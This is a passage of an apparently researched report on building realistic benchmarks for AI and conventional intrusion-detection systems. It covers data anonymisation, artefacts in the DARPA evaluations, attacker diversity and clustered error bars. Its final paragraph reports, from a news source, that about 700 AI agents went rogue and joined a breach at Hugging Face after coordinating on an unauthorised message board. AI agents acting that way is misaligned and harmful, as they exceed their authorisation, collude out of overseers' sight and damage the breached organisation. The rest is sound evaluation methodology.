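The customers' own analysts supplied the triage labels, grading each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive", which Freitas and Gharib describe as informational. For 26,000 alerts, the data also record what the customer did in response, such as isolating a device.

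"Benign positive" has no standard definition, so SOCs, and even analysts in the same SOC, use it differently. Microsoft tested its triage model on incidents from the region that GUIDE comes from, and 81% of the model's errors involved confusing this grade with another. Analysts also don't grade every kind of incident, so the labelled ones may not be typical.

By Freitas and Gharib's counts, the model mistook 220 of 1,149 true positives, or 19%, for something harmless. They describe this error as rare and put it at 2.4%, which is its share of all the incidents tested.

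To anonymize GUIDE, Microsoft first hashed the sensitive values, turning each into a fixed code. Hashing alone protects IP addresses poorly because anyone can hash every possible address and look for a match. Microsoft then replaced the codes with random identifiers and added noise to the timestamps. Each value keeps the same identifier throughout the dataset, so researchers can still see when two alerts involve the same account.

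Freitas and Gharib don't say which columns they treated as sensitive or how much noise they added. The columns include account names, device names, web addresses, file names and folder paths, most of which would identify customers if left unchanged. If random identifiers replaced them, an agent can't take some ordinary investigative steps, such as noticing that a file's name imitates a Windows program or that a web address imitates a bank's, or looking up an internet address in reports of earlier attacks. Depending on the amount of noise, it may also be unable to tell which of two events a few seconds apart came first.

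GUIDE also contains only the evidence attached to alerts, without the surrounding logs. With only that evidence, an agent investigating the accountancy firm's case would never find the second laptop, because no rule fired there. This loss is unrelated to privacy, so better pseudonyms wouldn't fix it.

GUIDE is still well suited to its stated main purpose, predicting the grade an analyst gave an incident. It has real incidents from thousands of organisations, which no staged dataset can match. A high score on it would show that a model can predict customers' triage decisions, but would be very weak evidence that the model can reconstruct an intrusion.

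### The Enron emails: cleaning after release

The US energy regulator published Enron's emails in 2003 after investigating the company, and people have been removing personal information from them ever since. The regulator judged that the public interest outweighed the risk to privacy, according to Nelson (2013), in *Roundup of Thoughts on the Enron Data Set PII*.

Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) reports that many of the Enron messages originally contained Social Security numbers and similar details, and that the regulator removed many of those messages from its online database at Enron's request. Carnegie Mellon University's version, which researchers have used widely, has about half a million messages from some 150 employees. According to the Library of Congress catalogue, this version omits all attachments and some messages that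 employees had asked to have deleted.

Ten years after the release, the software company Nuix and the legal standards group EDRM removed over 10,000 items with private information from another version. According to their announcement, reproduced in *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (Dissent, 2013), 572 items contained Social Security or other national identity numbers. Some were spreadsheets that listed dozens of people, so thousands of people's numbers had been exposed. Another 532 items contained highly personal matters, such as medical or legal problems. Nuix and EDRM could not clean the copies people had already downloaded.

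A more recent release, Intellekt's *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, omits a further 1,015 messages and 39,147 attachments from the copy Intellekt started with. Intellekt deleted 34,554 of those attachments only because its software couldn't extract any text from them. Most were small images, media files, fonts and similar files, so the loss hardly matters for research on email. The same policy could ruin an intrusion dataset, because the file that ordinary software can't read may be the malicious one. Intellekt says that sensitive material may remain and calls the result a "risk-reduced research corpus".

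Another release like the Enron emails is unlikely. Ball (2025) points out in *Still on Dial-Up* that Enron was bankrupt and had no business left to protect, that the regulator was willing to publish, and that modern privacy laws didn't yet exist. A company that has just survived a break-in still has a business to protect and has to comply with those laws.

### The Real Data Corpus: ethics review and encrypted copies

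Researchers left personal data in the Real Data Corpus and limited who could see it. They had built the corpus from used drives and memory cards bought around the world, many of which still held the previous owners' files. By February 2011, the non-US part of the corpus contained copies of 1,289 hard drives, 643 flash memory devices and 98 CDs.

According to Digital Corpora's *Real Data Corpus FAQ*, researchers who wanted access to the corpus needed approval from an ethics board at their own institution and from the Naval Postgraduate School. They had to explain why simulated data wouldn't be enough and how they would keep personal details out of their publications. Approved researchers could then receive encrypted copies, download selected parts or work on a computer that held the whole collection. When the FAQ was written, no board had blocked a project.

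According to the FAQ, the previous owners gave up their privacy rights under US law when they sold or discarded the devices. The FAQ still asks researchers to treat the contents as private, because many owners may have tried to erase their files and failed.

These controls let researchers use unaltered evidence for years, but access depended on someone continuing to administer them. The collection "is no longer available", according to Digital Corpora's *Real Data Corpus*, so new researchers can't rerun the published experiments on the same drives.

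### Public release or restricted access

The FAQ also contains the clearest argument for restricted access. Many of the people in the collection are identifiable and most never agreed to take part in research, but researchers had no practical substitute for the data. Restricting access let them use it. For researchers who didn't want to go through an ethics review, Digital Corpora recommended staged disks that anyone could download.

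By contrast, in *Issues and Etiquette Concerning Use of Shared Measurement Data*, Allman and Paxson (2007) strongly encourage wide sharing. Both had worked on the Berkeley recordings, which took several people months to prepare for release. But they say that anonymization can't guarantee protection and that publishers always release more information than they think. A university might therefore need different versions for professors, students and the public. They recommend written terms of use, such as a ban on trying to identify anyone. Such a ban won't stop a determined person, but a researcher who breaks it may get no more data and have trouble publishing. They add that data often become less sensitive with age, as addresses change and organisations fix their weaknesses.

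Coull and colleagues describe stricter arrangements without taking a side. A publisher could keep the data on a secured server and let researchers log in, or have its own staff run every analysis. They consider the second option inefficient and a possible obstacle to research, though it protects privacy better than the anonymization methods of the time.

Having the owner run the analysis may be easier when the analysis is a test of an AI agent. The owner can run the agent on its own machines and publish only the score, much as Hugging Face kept its attack data in-house by using an open-weight model. Keeping the test set private also helps keep the answers out of models' training data. But outsiders can't check the labels. Engelen and colleagues found the faults in CIC-IDS2017 by inspecting its raw traffic, which they could not have done if its makers had published only scores.

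## Making the background activity realistic

Replaying an intrusion in a laboratory produces data with no customer secrets to remove, but the data also lacks the ordinary activity that surrounded the real attack. The builder has to add a substitute for that activity, and the choice of substitute largely determines how hard the test is.

In the accountancy firm's case, the main clue was that the clerk's account signed in to a server it had never used. Suppose the laboratory version has four simulated employees who use the same two servers every day. The clerk's sign-in is then the only one to a new server, and an agent can find the theft by listing first-time sign-ins. At a real firm, new staff and changed duties also produce harmless first-time sign-ins, so the agent would have to work out which ones mattered.

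Laboratory data can also contain construction artefacts, which are differences between attack and background activity that come from how the builder made the data. If the testers ran every attack from a computer whose clock was an hour slow, a program could get a perfect score by looking for slow clocks, but it would be useless anywhere else. The best-documented case is a pair of evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA in 1998 and 1999.

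### A simulated air force base

The evaluations tested intrusion detection systems, programs that search network traffic or a computer's logs for signs of attack. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe the first of these evaluations in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. They knew of no earlier evaluation that had run many systems on shared data with a wide variety of attacks and also measured false alarms.

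The team built a private network that imitated the traffic between a small air force base and the internet. It had considered attacking a working network and recording the result, but this would have exposed private information and could have stopped important work. It had also considered sanitizing real recordings and inserting attacks into them, but somebody would have had to examine every email and file transfer, and the inserted attacks might have left artefacts.

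Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers, managers and other users. A simulated programmer mostly edited and compiled code, read manual pages and sent mail. Statistical profiles determined how often each type of user ran each command, when they logged in and for how long. Some of the emails were real messages from public mailing lists, while a program composed others using word-pair frequencies from about 10,000 real emails. The network had no internet connection, so the team stored pages from thousands of popular websites in advance. Modified software made a few real computers appear as thousands. People did the jobs that were too complex to automate, such as upgrading software.

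The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against this network. Some overloaded or crashed a service, some probed for weaknesses, some gave an outsider access to a machine, and some gave an ordinary user an administrator's powers. The team based some scenarios on transcripts of actual Air Force intrusions, and spent between a week and a month preparing each attack. It also guarded against at least one kind of artefact by having harmless users use any unusual service that an attack used.

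Six research groups received seven weeks of labelled training data and then two weeks of unlabelled test data with 120 attacks. Each group returned a list of suspicious connections, with a score for how likely each connection was to be an attack. Lincoln plotted the share of attacks each system caught against its number of false alarms per day. The best system caught about 75% of the attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. But in two of the four attack categories, the leading systems caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks that had not appeared in the training data.

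For the second evaluation, Lincoln added a Windows computer, attacks from inside the base and two weeks of attack-free training data. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight groups entered 18 systems. Under simpler scoring rules, an alarm counted as correct if it named the right victim and came during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. The best systems caught 72% of old attacks on average and 19% of new ones. Almost all the systems reached their highest detection rate with ten or fewer false alarms a day.

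### McHugh's critique

False alarms come entirely from background traffic, so an evaluation's false-alarm figures are meaningful only if its simulated traffic triggers about as many as real traffic would. The organisers of the 1998 and 1999 DARPA intrusion detection evaluations said that their traffic resembled that of Air Force bases. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000), John McHugh found no pilot study and no published evidence that they had checked the resemblance.

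McHugh had reasons to doubt that the background traffic resembled real traffic. Real networks carry many malformed and odd-looking packets, which researchers call "crud", and badly written software can send sudden floods of packets that look just like an attack. As far as he could tell, the organisers had not considered including any of this.

The simulated base also had very little network traffic. On four days of training data that he checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for one university building with about 100 workstations. The 1999 traffic was no heavier. Lippmann and colleagues report about 411 megabytes a day, or roughly 42 kilobits per second over a 22-hour day. They concede that this was low for a large site, but say it matched what they had measured when the project began.

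Low traffic matters because the organisers counted false alarms per day. They did this because an analyst can check only so many in a day, but the same detector will raise more false alarms on a busier network. McHugh estimated that traffic at megabit rates might increase the number ten- to a hundredfold, so ten a day would become 100 to 1,000. The organisers considered a system almost unusable once false alarms exceeded the hundreds.

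The attacks had an unrealistic pattern too. The 1998 data contained 64 probes and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain an administrator's powers, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks. Three computers received most of the test attacks. A participant could have noticed this in the training data and configured its system to ignore every other machine, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so. Ignoring those machines would have reduced false alarms without making the system any better.

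His critique shows that the organisers had not demonstrated realism, but it does not show that a particular score was wrong. He asked whether the artificial setting mattered and answered "Perhaps and perhaps not", adding that it was up to the experimenters to prove that it didn't.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, gave direct evidence that it did matter. They wrote a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work". It reads one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the packet that opens each incoming connection. It records which values occur during a week of attack-free training data, then raises an alarm during the test when it sees a new value.

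The detector caught 79 of the 177 attacks visible in the recordings (45%) by reading the third byte of the sender's internet address, with 43 false alarms in two weeks. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation caught between 40% and 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. This comparison slightly favors the detector, because the third byte was the best of several that Mahoney and Chan tried on the test data. But the detector would have caught at least 64 attacks with any of the other three address bytes.

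Mahoney and Chan then added an hour of real traffic from their university department's main server for each hour of existing traffic, shifting the real traffic's timestamps so that the two appeared to occur at the same time. They retrained and retested the detector on the mixture.

| Byte the detector reads | Simulated traffic: attacks caught | False alarms | With real traffic: attacks caught | False alarms |
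|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Sender's address, second byte | 67 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live (limits how many routers a packet may cross) | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte (how much data the sender will accept) | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Destination port, high byte (which service the sender wants) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

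The address bytes had worked because the simulated base had so few visitors. Although it appeared to have thousands of hosts, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to it in two attack-free weeks, so almost any attacker's address was new. The university server had 24,924 visitors. Once their traffic was part of the training data, the last three address bytes never took a new value in the test, and the detector raised no alarms from them. The first byte still revealed one attack, neptune, which forges addresses from a range that had not been assigned to anyone, so those addresses are a genuine sign of an attack.

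Hostile packets often had a time-to-live value one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because Lincoln generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same address.

The simulated traffic was also more uniform than real traffic. Every simulated mail connection began with a greeting, except in two attacks. A rule requiring a greeting would have caught both, but about 3% of real mail connections on the university server also left it out. All 214 simulated connections for secure remote login used the same software version, while the 666 real ones used 32 versions. The packets in one simulated attack, smurf, also contained checksum errors that the real attack should not produce.

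More serious detectors had benefited too. LERAD, which Mahoney and Chan had developed earlier, learns rules about incoming connections. It caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixture. They judged whether each detection rested on something that could plausibly reveal that attack. For example, an unfamiliar address could plausibly reveal someone guessing passwords on a private service, but not an attack on a public website, where new visitors are normal. By this standard, 38 detections were implausible in the simulated traffic and 5 in the mixture.

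The plausible ones also fell, from 49 to 25. Mixing in real traffic therefore removed artefacts and also made the attacks harder to find for legitimate reasons, as a working network would.

The scoring rule had probably also counted lucky alarms as detections. In one setting, it credited a detector called SPADE with detecting six attacks in the simulated data. SPADE looks only at packets that open a connection, and five of the six attacks produce no such packets. Its alarms for those five had presumably just come at the right time and listed the right machine.

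The real traffic came from only one server at one university, mostly in 2002, so some of its extra variety may reflect newer software. It also contained some attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests that Mahoney and Chan found by hand, and alarms about these would have counted as false. Mahoney and Chan call their standard of plausibility somewhat subjective. Because the server had a single address, mixing its traffic with the simulation could not show whether the simulated destination addresses were artefacts too. None of these limits offers another explanation for why one byte of the sender's address was enough to detect 79 attacks.

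### The organisers' case

Lippmann and colleagues say that the organisers' main purpose was to reveal weaknesses so that researchers could fix them, as DARPA's yearly tests had done for speech recognition. This was a more modest aim than predicting how a system would perform at a real site. The organisers also wanted to give newcomers shared data. More than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 data by the time the team reported on the second evaluation, and KDD Cup 99, a well-known machine-learning contest, used a processed part of it.

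In their account of the 1999 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues warn that the low false-alarm rates "should not be misinterpreted", and say the light and fairly steady background traffic may have caused them. They list the simple network and the lenient scoring as further limits, and say they planned to check the rates on live traffic.

This is a reasonable defence of the evaluations as a tool for developers. The finding that systems missed new attacks probably still holds despite the criticism, since most of the known artefacts made attacks easier to notice. The defence is weaker for the other stated aim, an "unbiased measurement of current performance levels". Developers who used the data to look for weaknesses could also be misled, because a system that relied on strange addresses would appear to have none.

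Mahoney and Chan thought it impractical to synthesize internet traffic accurately, but believed that Lincoln had simulated most of the attacks correctly. They therefore proposed keeping the attacks and using real traffic as the background. Real traffic contains private messages and passwords, so a mixed dataset is much harder to publish than a simulated one, a problem the organisers had wanted to avoid.

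Lincoln went on to develop a new test bed, LARIAT. In their paper about it, *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann still call the earlier background traffic realistic. But in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Haines and a third Lincoln researcher joined Mell and Hu of NIST in writing that the field had "no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous methodology" for testing these systems.

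Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, describe the data as still widely used despite its known artefacts. Using their own tool, they easily detected the absence of damaged packets and also found extreme variation in the traffic over time.

### Why results from a closed setting don't carry over

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) ask why machine learning has done so much better in other fields than in detecting intrusions. They mainly argue that finding attacks is a fundamentally different and harder kind of task. They discuss difficulties including the serious consequences of errors, the diversity of network traffic and the problem of evaluation.

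The simulated base was close to a closed world, where the training examples cover nearly everything that can appear later. Half of its 29 outside addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a detector soon had examples of every regular address and could safely treat a new one as an attacker. On the university server, 53% of the addresses appeared only in the second half of the recordings, so new but harmless addresses would have kept appearing however long a detector trained.

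Because of that gap, a detector moved from the closed setting to the open one raises more false alarms, since harmless activity keeps changing. It also misses attacks it used to catch, because the values that distinguished them now occur in harmless traffic too. Mahoney and Chan's time-to-live detector went from catching 24 attacks with 4 false alarms to catching 5 attacks with 43 false alarms.

An AI agent doesn't usually learn what is normal from a benchmark's training weeks, so it won't fail in exactly this way. But it still has to decide whether something unusual is harmful, and a test with few unusual but harmless events makes that decision too easy.

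### Signs of ordinary use on a disk

Makers of forensic disk images have the same problem with files instead of packets. If a disk holds only a fresh operating system and the stolen documents, the answer is obvious. This is why Woods and colleagues asked for realistic wear, and why the people who played the staff of M57-Patents did ordinary office work between their scripted tasks. Human actors are expensive, so several projects have tried to automate their work.

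Scanlon and colleagues describe one such program, Forensig2, which carries out an instructor's script as if a user were at the keyboard. Random choices in the script give each student a different disk with the same underlying problem. The program makes those choices in a first pass and saves them as a fixed script for the second pass, so the instructor can rebuild exactly the same disk later. The program also produces the answers. A second program, ForGe, builds disks through a graphical interface and can hide data in places that a normal file listing doesn't show.

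In Scanlon and colleagues' own system, EviPlant, every student starts with the same clean disk. The instructor uses a copy of that disk as a criminal or an ordinary office worker might, and a program then extracts everything that changed into a small package. One package could hold a crime, another a month of browsing by a particular kind of person. Instructors could share packages of ordinary use and combine them with different crimes. However, two packages may change the same file, and if nobody understands the file's format well enough to merge the changes, one version overwrites the other and the disk loses traces it should contain.

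Automating background activity makes it easy to produce and repeat, keeps real people's secrets out of it, and lets the builder know which activity is harmless. But simulated users do only what someone thought to script. Randomizing their actions varies the order and details, but doesn't add the misspelt commands, outdated programs and odd habits that Mahoney and Chan found on a single university server.

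Reusing the same background can also create an artefact. A student who still has EviPlant's clean disk could compare it with the finished one to list everything the packages added. Packages of ordinary use make that list longer, but a student who had seen them in an earlier exercise could exclude them.

### Tests for artefacts

The studies of network data offer three practical checks.

A trivial baseline is a program too simple to recognise attacks, such as the one-byte detector. If it scores about as well as serious systems, the test can't show that those systems recognise attacks either. Lincoln included its own baseline in 1998, a program that counted suspicious keywords. It caught fewer than 30% of the attempts to gain an administrator's powers, even at 500 false alarms a day. This suggested that counting keywords was not enough to do well on the test, but it could not reveal artefacts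 in addresses, because a baseline can rule out only the shortcut it uses.

Researchers can also remove a suspect field and see how far the score falls. Mahoney and Chan left the time-to-live field out of PHAD, one of their detectors, because they knew the field was an artefact. Flood similarly removed suspiciously informative features from UNSW-NB15. This check works only if someone already suspects the right field.

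Mixing in real activity can expose unsuspected artefacts, but only if the real data contain the same kind of activity as the simulation. The university server had no traffic for telnet, an old remote-login service, so Mahoney and Chan could not test that part of the simulation. They also had to make sure the detectors couldn't tell the two sources apart. For SPADE, they gave the real traffic the addresses of Lincoln's victim machines, since the detector might otherwise have learned separate patterns for each source.

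Among the AI benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, SecRespond comes closest to having a trivial baseline, because it also ran an ordinary security scanner on the same disks. But a scanner doesn't look for traces of the test platform, such as the labelled access keys on the two Windows hosts, so the comparison can't show whether these traces helped the agents.

SIABench removed one kind of giveaway by using neutral file names. AWS published no results from running a simple program on SIR-Bench, and neither SIR-Bench nor SecRespond tests agents against harmless activity recorded at a working company.

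The two-rule shortcut would beat the best agent tested on ALERT-BENCH, which shows how much a trivial baseline can reveal. The published counts are enough to work this out, just as the 1999 recordings were enough to expose the 29 addresses, but someone had to check the data to find either problem.

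## Covering enough different attackers

ALERT-BENCH has 225 attack alerts, all from the same multi-stage attack. An agent could judge every one correctly and still miss a different intruder. To test for this, a builder needs attacks that differ from one another.

"Diverse" can mean that a dataset has many techniques, many complete intrusions, or many independent attackers, each with their own tools, working hours and ways of reacting when something fails. Builders often report the number of ATT&CK techniques, which measures only the variety of techniques. The payroll theft at the accountancy firm used about four: a phishing attachment, a script, a stolen account and a transfer of files to an outside server. Here it is beside two other invented collections:

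| Collection | Techniques | Complete intrusions | Independent attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester records each of the four techniques separately | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The payroll theft | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty gangs each rob a different firm in the same four steps | 4 | 20 | 20 |

The technique count is the same for all of them, although an agent tested on the twenty thefts would meet far more variety.

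### The OTRF Security Datasets

Many public recordings of individual attack techniques come from the Security Datasets project of the Open Threat Research Forge (OTRF). Roberto Rodriguez and Jose Luis Rodriguez started it under the name Mordor. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's repository to May 2018.

To make a recording, someone carries out an attack procedure on a laboratory network and saves the computers' logs, sometimes with a capture of the network traffic. The recording also includes harmless events from around the same time. According to its page, Open Threat Research's *Mordor* project keeps these events so that analysts can test ways of combining data sources and perhaps reduce false alarms.

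Each recording comes with a description, an author, a date, the matching ATT&CK entries and the steps for repeating the attack. MSTICPy's *Open Threat Research Security Datasets data provider and browser*, the manual for a library that can download the recordings, shows an example from August 2020 in which the attacker obtains password hashes by abusing the way Windows directory servers copy data to each other. The example's ATT&CK labels are the technique "OS Credential Dumping" and the tactic "Credential Access".

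Those labels describe the recording as a whole but don't mark which events belong to the attack, which is presumably why the older project page described it only as "semi-labeled data". Scoring an agent event by event requires adding labels. For *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) derived these labels from a public format for detection rules.

The attackers are security researchers. The project invites contributions from anyone, and in *Sharing the first SimuLand dataset to expedite research* (2021), Microsoft announced that it would add all the data from its own attack simulations. The project's laboratory networks exist only to simulate adversaries and generate datasets, according to the slides for *When Worlds Collide* (2020), a Black Hills Information Security webcast with Roberto Rodriguez.

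Many of the recordings use the same attack framework, Empire. Of the first 15 that MSTICPy lists, 11 have names beginning with "empire". The list is alphabetical and these 15 mostly cover password theft, so the share may be lower in the rest of it. Still, an agent could do well on those 11 by recognising patterns typical of Empire.

None of this matters much for the project's main purpose, which is to help analysts develop and test detection rules. To write a rule for one technique, analysts need a clean example of that technique, and the project provides many such examples for free.

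### A procedure and an intrusion

Chona and colleagues used 106 of these procedures, which cover 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. Their software shifts the recordings in time, disguises the names in them and joins them into campaigns, and they tested models on 26 of these campaigns. The resulting log is long and contains many attacks, but the number of sub-techniques doesn't measure how many intruders planned a break-in from start to finish.

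In a real intrusion, each step depends on the last. The accountancy firm's intruder signed in to the file server because the clerk's account could reach it, and would have tried something else if the sign-in had failed. Investigators use this dependence to trace an intrusion from one step to the next. If a builder joins a recording of password theft to an unrelated recording of file theft, the stolen password may have nothing to do with how the files were taken, and an agent may waste time looking for a connection.

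The length of an intrusion also matters, because over several days an intruder can stop and return, some logs may expire, and the first alert may come long after the break-in. Anand and colleagues cut each of their 26 OpTC scenarios to 20 seconds of log, ten before the attack activity and ten after. Three attacks in DARPA's fifth exercise lasted 8, 19 and 41 minutes, according to the documentation of PIDSMaker, a framework for testing detectors. *Kairos* (2023) describes a DARPA exercise in which the red team simulated a three-day attack. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about five days.

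OTRF has also published a longer recording of a simulated attack by a group known as APT29. According to Mordor Labs' *APT29 Evaluations*, the team built a network similar to the one MITRE had used in its product evaluations and followed MITRE's plan for imitating the group. The network had eight accounts. The guide recommends starting the recording "right before emulating adversary techniques", which would leave almost no sign-in history for an agent to compare the attack with.

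### Many names, many hands

A plan based on a known group reproduces the group's techniques but not necessarily its habits. *Windows-APT 2025 Dataset* (Mozaffari, Yazdinejad and Dehghantanha, 2026) offers 36 scenarios drawn from ATT&CK's profiles of different attackers. The scenarios vary in their techniques, but one automated tool, MITRE's Caldera, ran them all in one Windows environment, so they can't show how 36 groups would have behaved.

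The GAMBiT project recruited many attackers to study how psychological biases affect intruders. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes three experiments run between July 2024 and March 2025, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. They worked at their own pace for two eight-hour days on a simulated company network, with goals such as finding targets and taking data out. The team recorded their keystrokes, commands and notes, along with the network traffic and the alerts they set off. All three datasets are available to other researchers.

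A related paper, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), follows one participant who never got past an early machine. Over the 16 hours, the participant seemed to fall for more and more of the triggers that the team had placed in the network to provoke biased behaviour. The paper suggests time pressure, frustration and fatigue as possible reasons, though the participant may not have met many triggers until later. A script that replays a successful attack would not include this lack of progress or change in behaviour.

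GAMBiT covers independent attackers well, but their starting machines and target networks vary little. Every participant in an experiment started from the same standard attack machine and attacked a simulated company, so the data can't be used to test whether an agent that learned to investigate that network could investigate a different one.

### The intrusions nobody reports

Real incidents are only a partial remedy, because they reach a dataset only if somebody detected them, had enough records to investigate them and was willing to share the result. If the accountancy firm's intruder had used the clerk's password from the start and triggered no rule, the firm might never have noticed the theft, and nobody could have built a test from it.

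*Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) acknowledges that its data on 115 criminal groups and 484 pieces of malware include only techniques that security experts identified and reported, so any that went undetected are missing. AWS's 129 incident patterns and the 372 compromised hosts behind SecRespond also leave out undetected attacks, since both companies had to know about an attack to include it.

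Unnoticed intrusions are probably harder to detect than reported ones. An agent that finds 90% of the attacks in a set of reported incidents may therefore find a smaller share of all attacks, and nobody can calculate how much smaller without knowing how many went unnoticed.

Many of the remaining cases are unavailable because the organizations that hold the data are unwilling to share it. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of research on responding to intrusions in companies, found that nearly all the systems it studied had been tested on simulated attacks. It identified only one, Latte, whose test data included a real case of an intruder moving between machines.

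Testers know what they did in a staged attack, so no one needs to have detected it. But testers who choose their methods from published reports will reproduce the gaps in those reports. There is also some evidence that success on staged attacks doesn't carry over to real ones. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested five leading detectors of the kind that researchers usually evaluate on DARPA's data. The detectors performed poorly on two real attacks, one to mine cryptocurrency and one to steal information. Two attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The paper also notes that the victims' activity in DARPA's data was simple, so the attacks may not have been the only reason for the poor results.

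### Comparing datasets with reported attacks

A builder could check for gaps by comparing the techniques in a dataset with how often incident responders encounter each one. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the AI benchmarks. Two studies of older network datasets make a fairly similar comparison, but they use ATT&CK's lists of techniques particular attackers have used instead of counts from responders' cases.

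In *Mind the Gap*, Tory, Hasan and colleagues (2025) collected 274 techniques that ATT&CK links to 15 groups, campaigns and malware families relevant to the energy sector. They kept the 94 that a network sensor could observe and asked two language models, Claude and Gemini, how well five datasets covered them. The best average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.56 for Sherlock, a simulation of power grids, and 0.55 for CIC-IDS2017. Two datasets from water plants scored 0.38. None of the five covered the use of Windows administrative shares to move between machines, which the researchers consider crucial in attacks on energy companies.

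These scores are generous. The two models answered five yes-or-no questions about each technique, worth 0.2 each. Only two questions were about whether the dataset contained the attack; the other three were about whether it had the right protocol, setting and measurements. A dataset could earn 0.6 before the final classification without any examples of the technique. The models agreed on only 51.9% of their judgements, and on just 31.9% for Sherlock, the top-ranked dataset. Tory and colleagues used the lower rating whenever they disagreed, which limits the exaggeration but doesn't make the ranking reliable.

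Khanom, Khan and colleagues (2026) did the same for banking in *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage*, with four language models and 68 techniques. They gave more weight to techniques that many banking attackers use, and they separated direct examples from related activity. UNSW-NB15 had the highest weighted coverage, at 82.2%, but only 18.4% came from direct examples, so a bank relying on the higher figure would be far too confident in the dataset's coverage.

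Even this weighting can't show how common a technique is, because ATT&CK records whether a group has used a technique, not how many times. Counts from written reports are a slightly better measure. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), the most frequent techniques are copying tools onto a victim's machine, encrypting data to cause damage, disguising files, phishing, and sending data out through the channel used to control the malware. Cryptocurrency mining, the intruder's aim in all of SecRespond's Linux scenarios, is not among them, though companies probably write more reports about ransomware than about mining.

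### Why 794 cases are not 794 incidents

Begimher and colleagues made SIR-Bench's 794 cases by varying 129 seed patterns. Suppose their agent can't recognise one way of abusing a cloud account, and so fails all six cases built from that pattern. The six failures reveal one weakness, but an ordinary error calculation would count them as separate evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this. He treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For n independent questions it is:

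standard error = √(variance of the scores ÷ n)

If the questions come in related groups, or clusters, Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

clustered error = √(standard error² + S ÷ n²)

S is a sum over all pairs of different questions from the same cluster, with each pair counted in both orders. Each term is the product of the two questions' scores after subtracting the test's average from each. If the agent tends to pass or fail a whole cluster together, most products are positive and the error grows. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction disappears.

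Miller calculated both errors for three language tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each question in different languages. The last column below shows the factor by which the error would grow if each cluster counted as a single question. This is the square root of the number of questions per cluster, assuming clusters of equal size.

| Test | Questions or cases | Clusters | Actual growth in error | Growth if each cluster counted once |
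|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 4.0 times |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 3.2 times |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 1.8 times |
| SIR-Bench | 794 | 129 | Not published | 2.5 times |

SIR-Bench's true figure probably lies between 1 and 2.5. It could be near the top if a new name or region hardly changes a case's difficulty, and lower if the variations with substituted techniques test different skills. Outsiders can't calculate it without the result for each case and a list of which cases share a seed. Miller advises publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Begimher and colleagues do this but don't report a clustered standard error.

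They do report that results varied by 1 to 3 percentage points over ten runs. That range measures how consistently the agent handles the same 794 cases, not how it would do on 129 new seeds. Miller points out that repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Other benchmarks draw on even fewer attacks. SecRespond's 280 checkpoints come from ten hosts. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, and 98 of its questions are about just one of them. With so few attacks, even a clustered standard error is only a rough estimate, since one unusual attack can change it considerably.

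Variations are still useful for comparing conditions. APTInvestBench turns its 56 reconstructed attacks into 370 cases by changing which logs the agent receives. When Wang and colleagues gave agents only the logs from individual computers, the share of the attackers' actions that agents supported with evidence fell by 1.6 percentage points. But agents no longer cited enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though that evidence was still in the logs. Many gains on other actions kept the overall drop small, and the team could see these changes only because it had repeated the same attacks with different logs.

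### AI attackers

It is unclear how many independent attackers the attack on Hugging Face should count as. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an independent investigation's finding that about 700 AI agents took part, out of 1,200 that had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Seven hundred agents that run on similar models and share their findings may well vary less in their behaviour than GAMBiT's 20 people.

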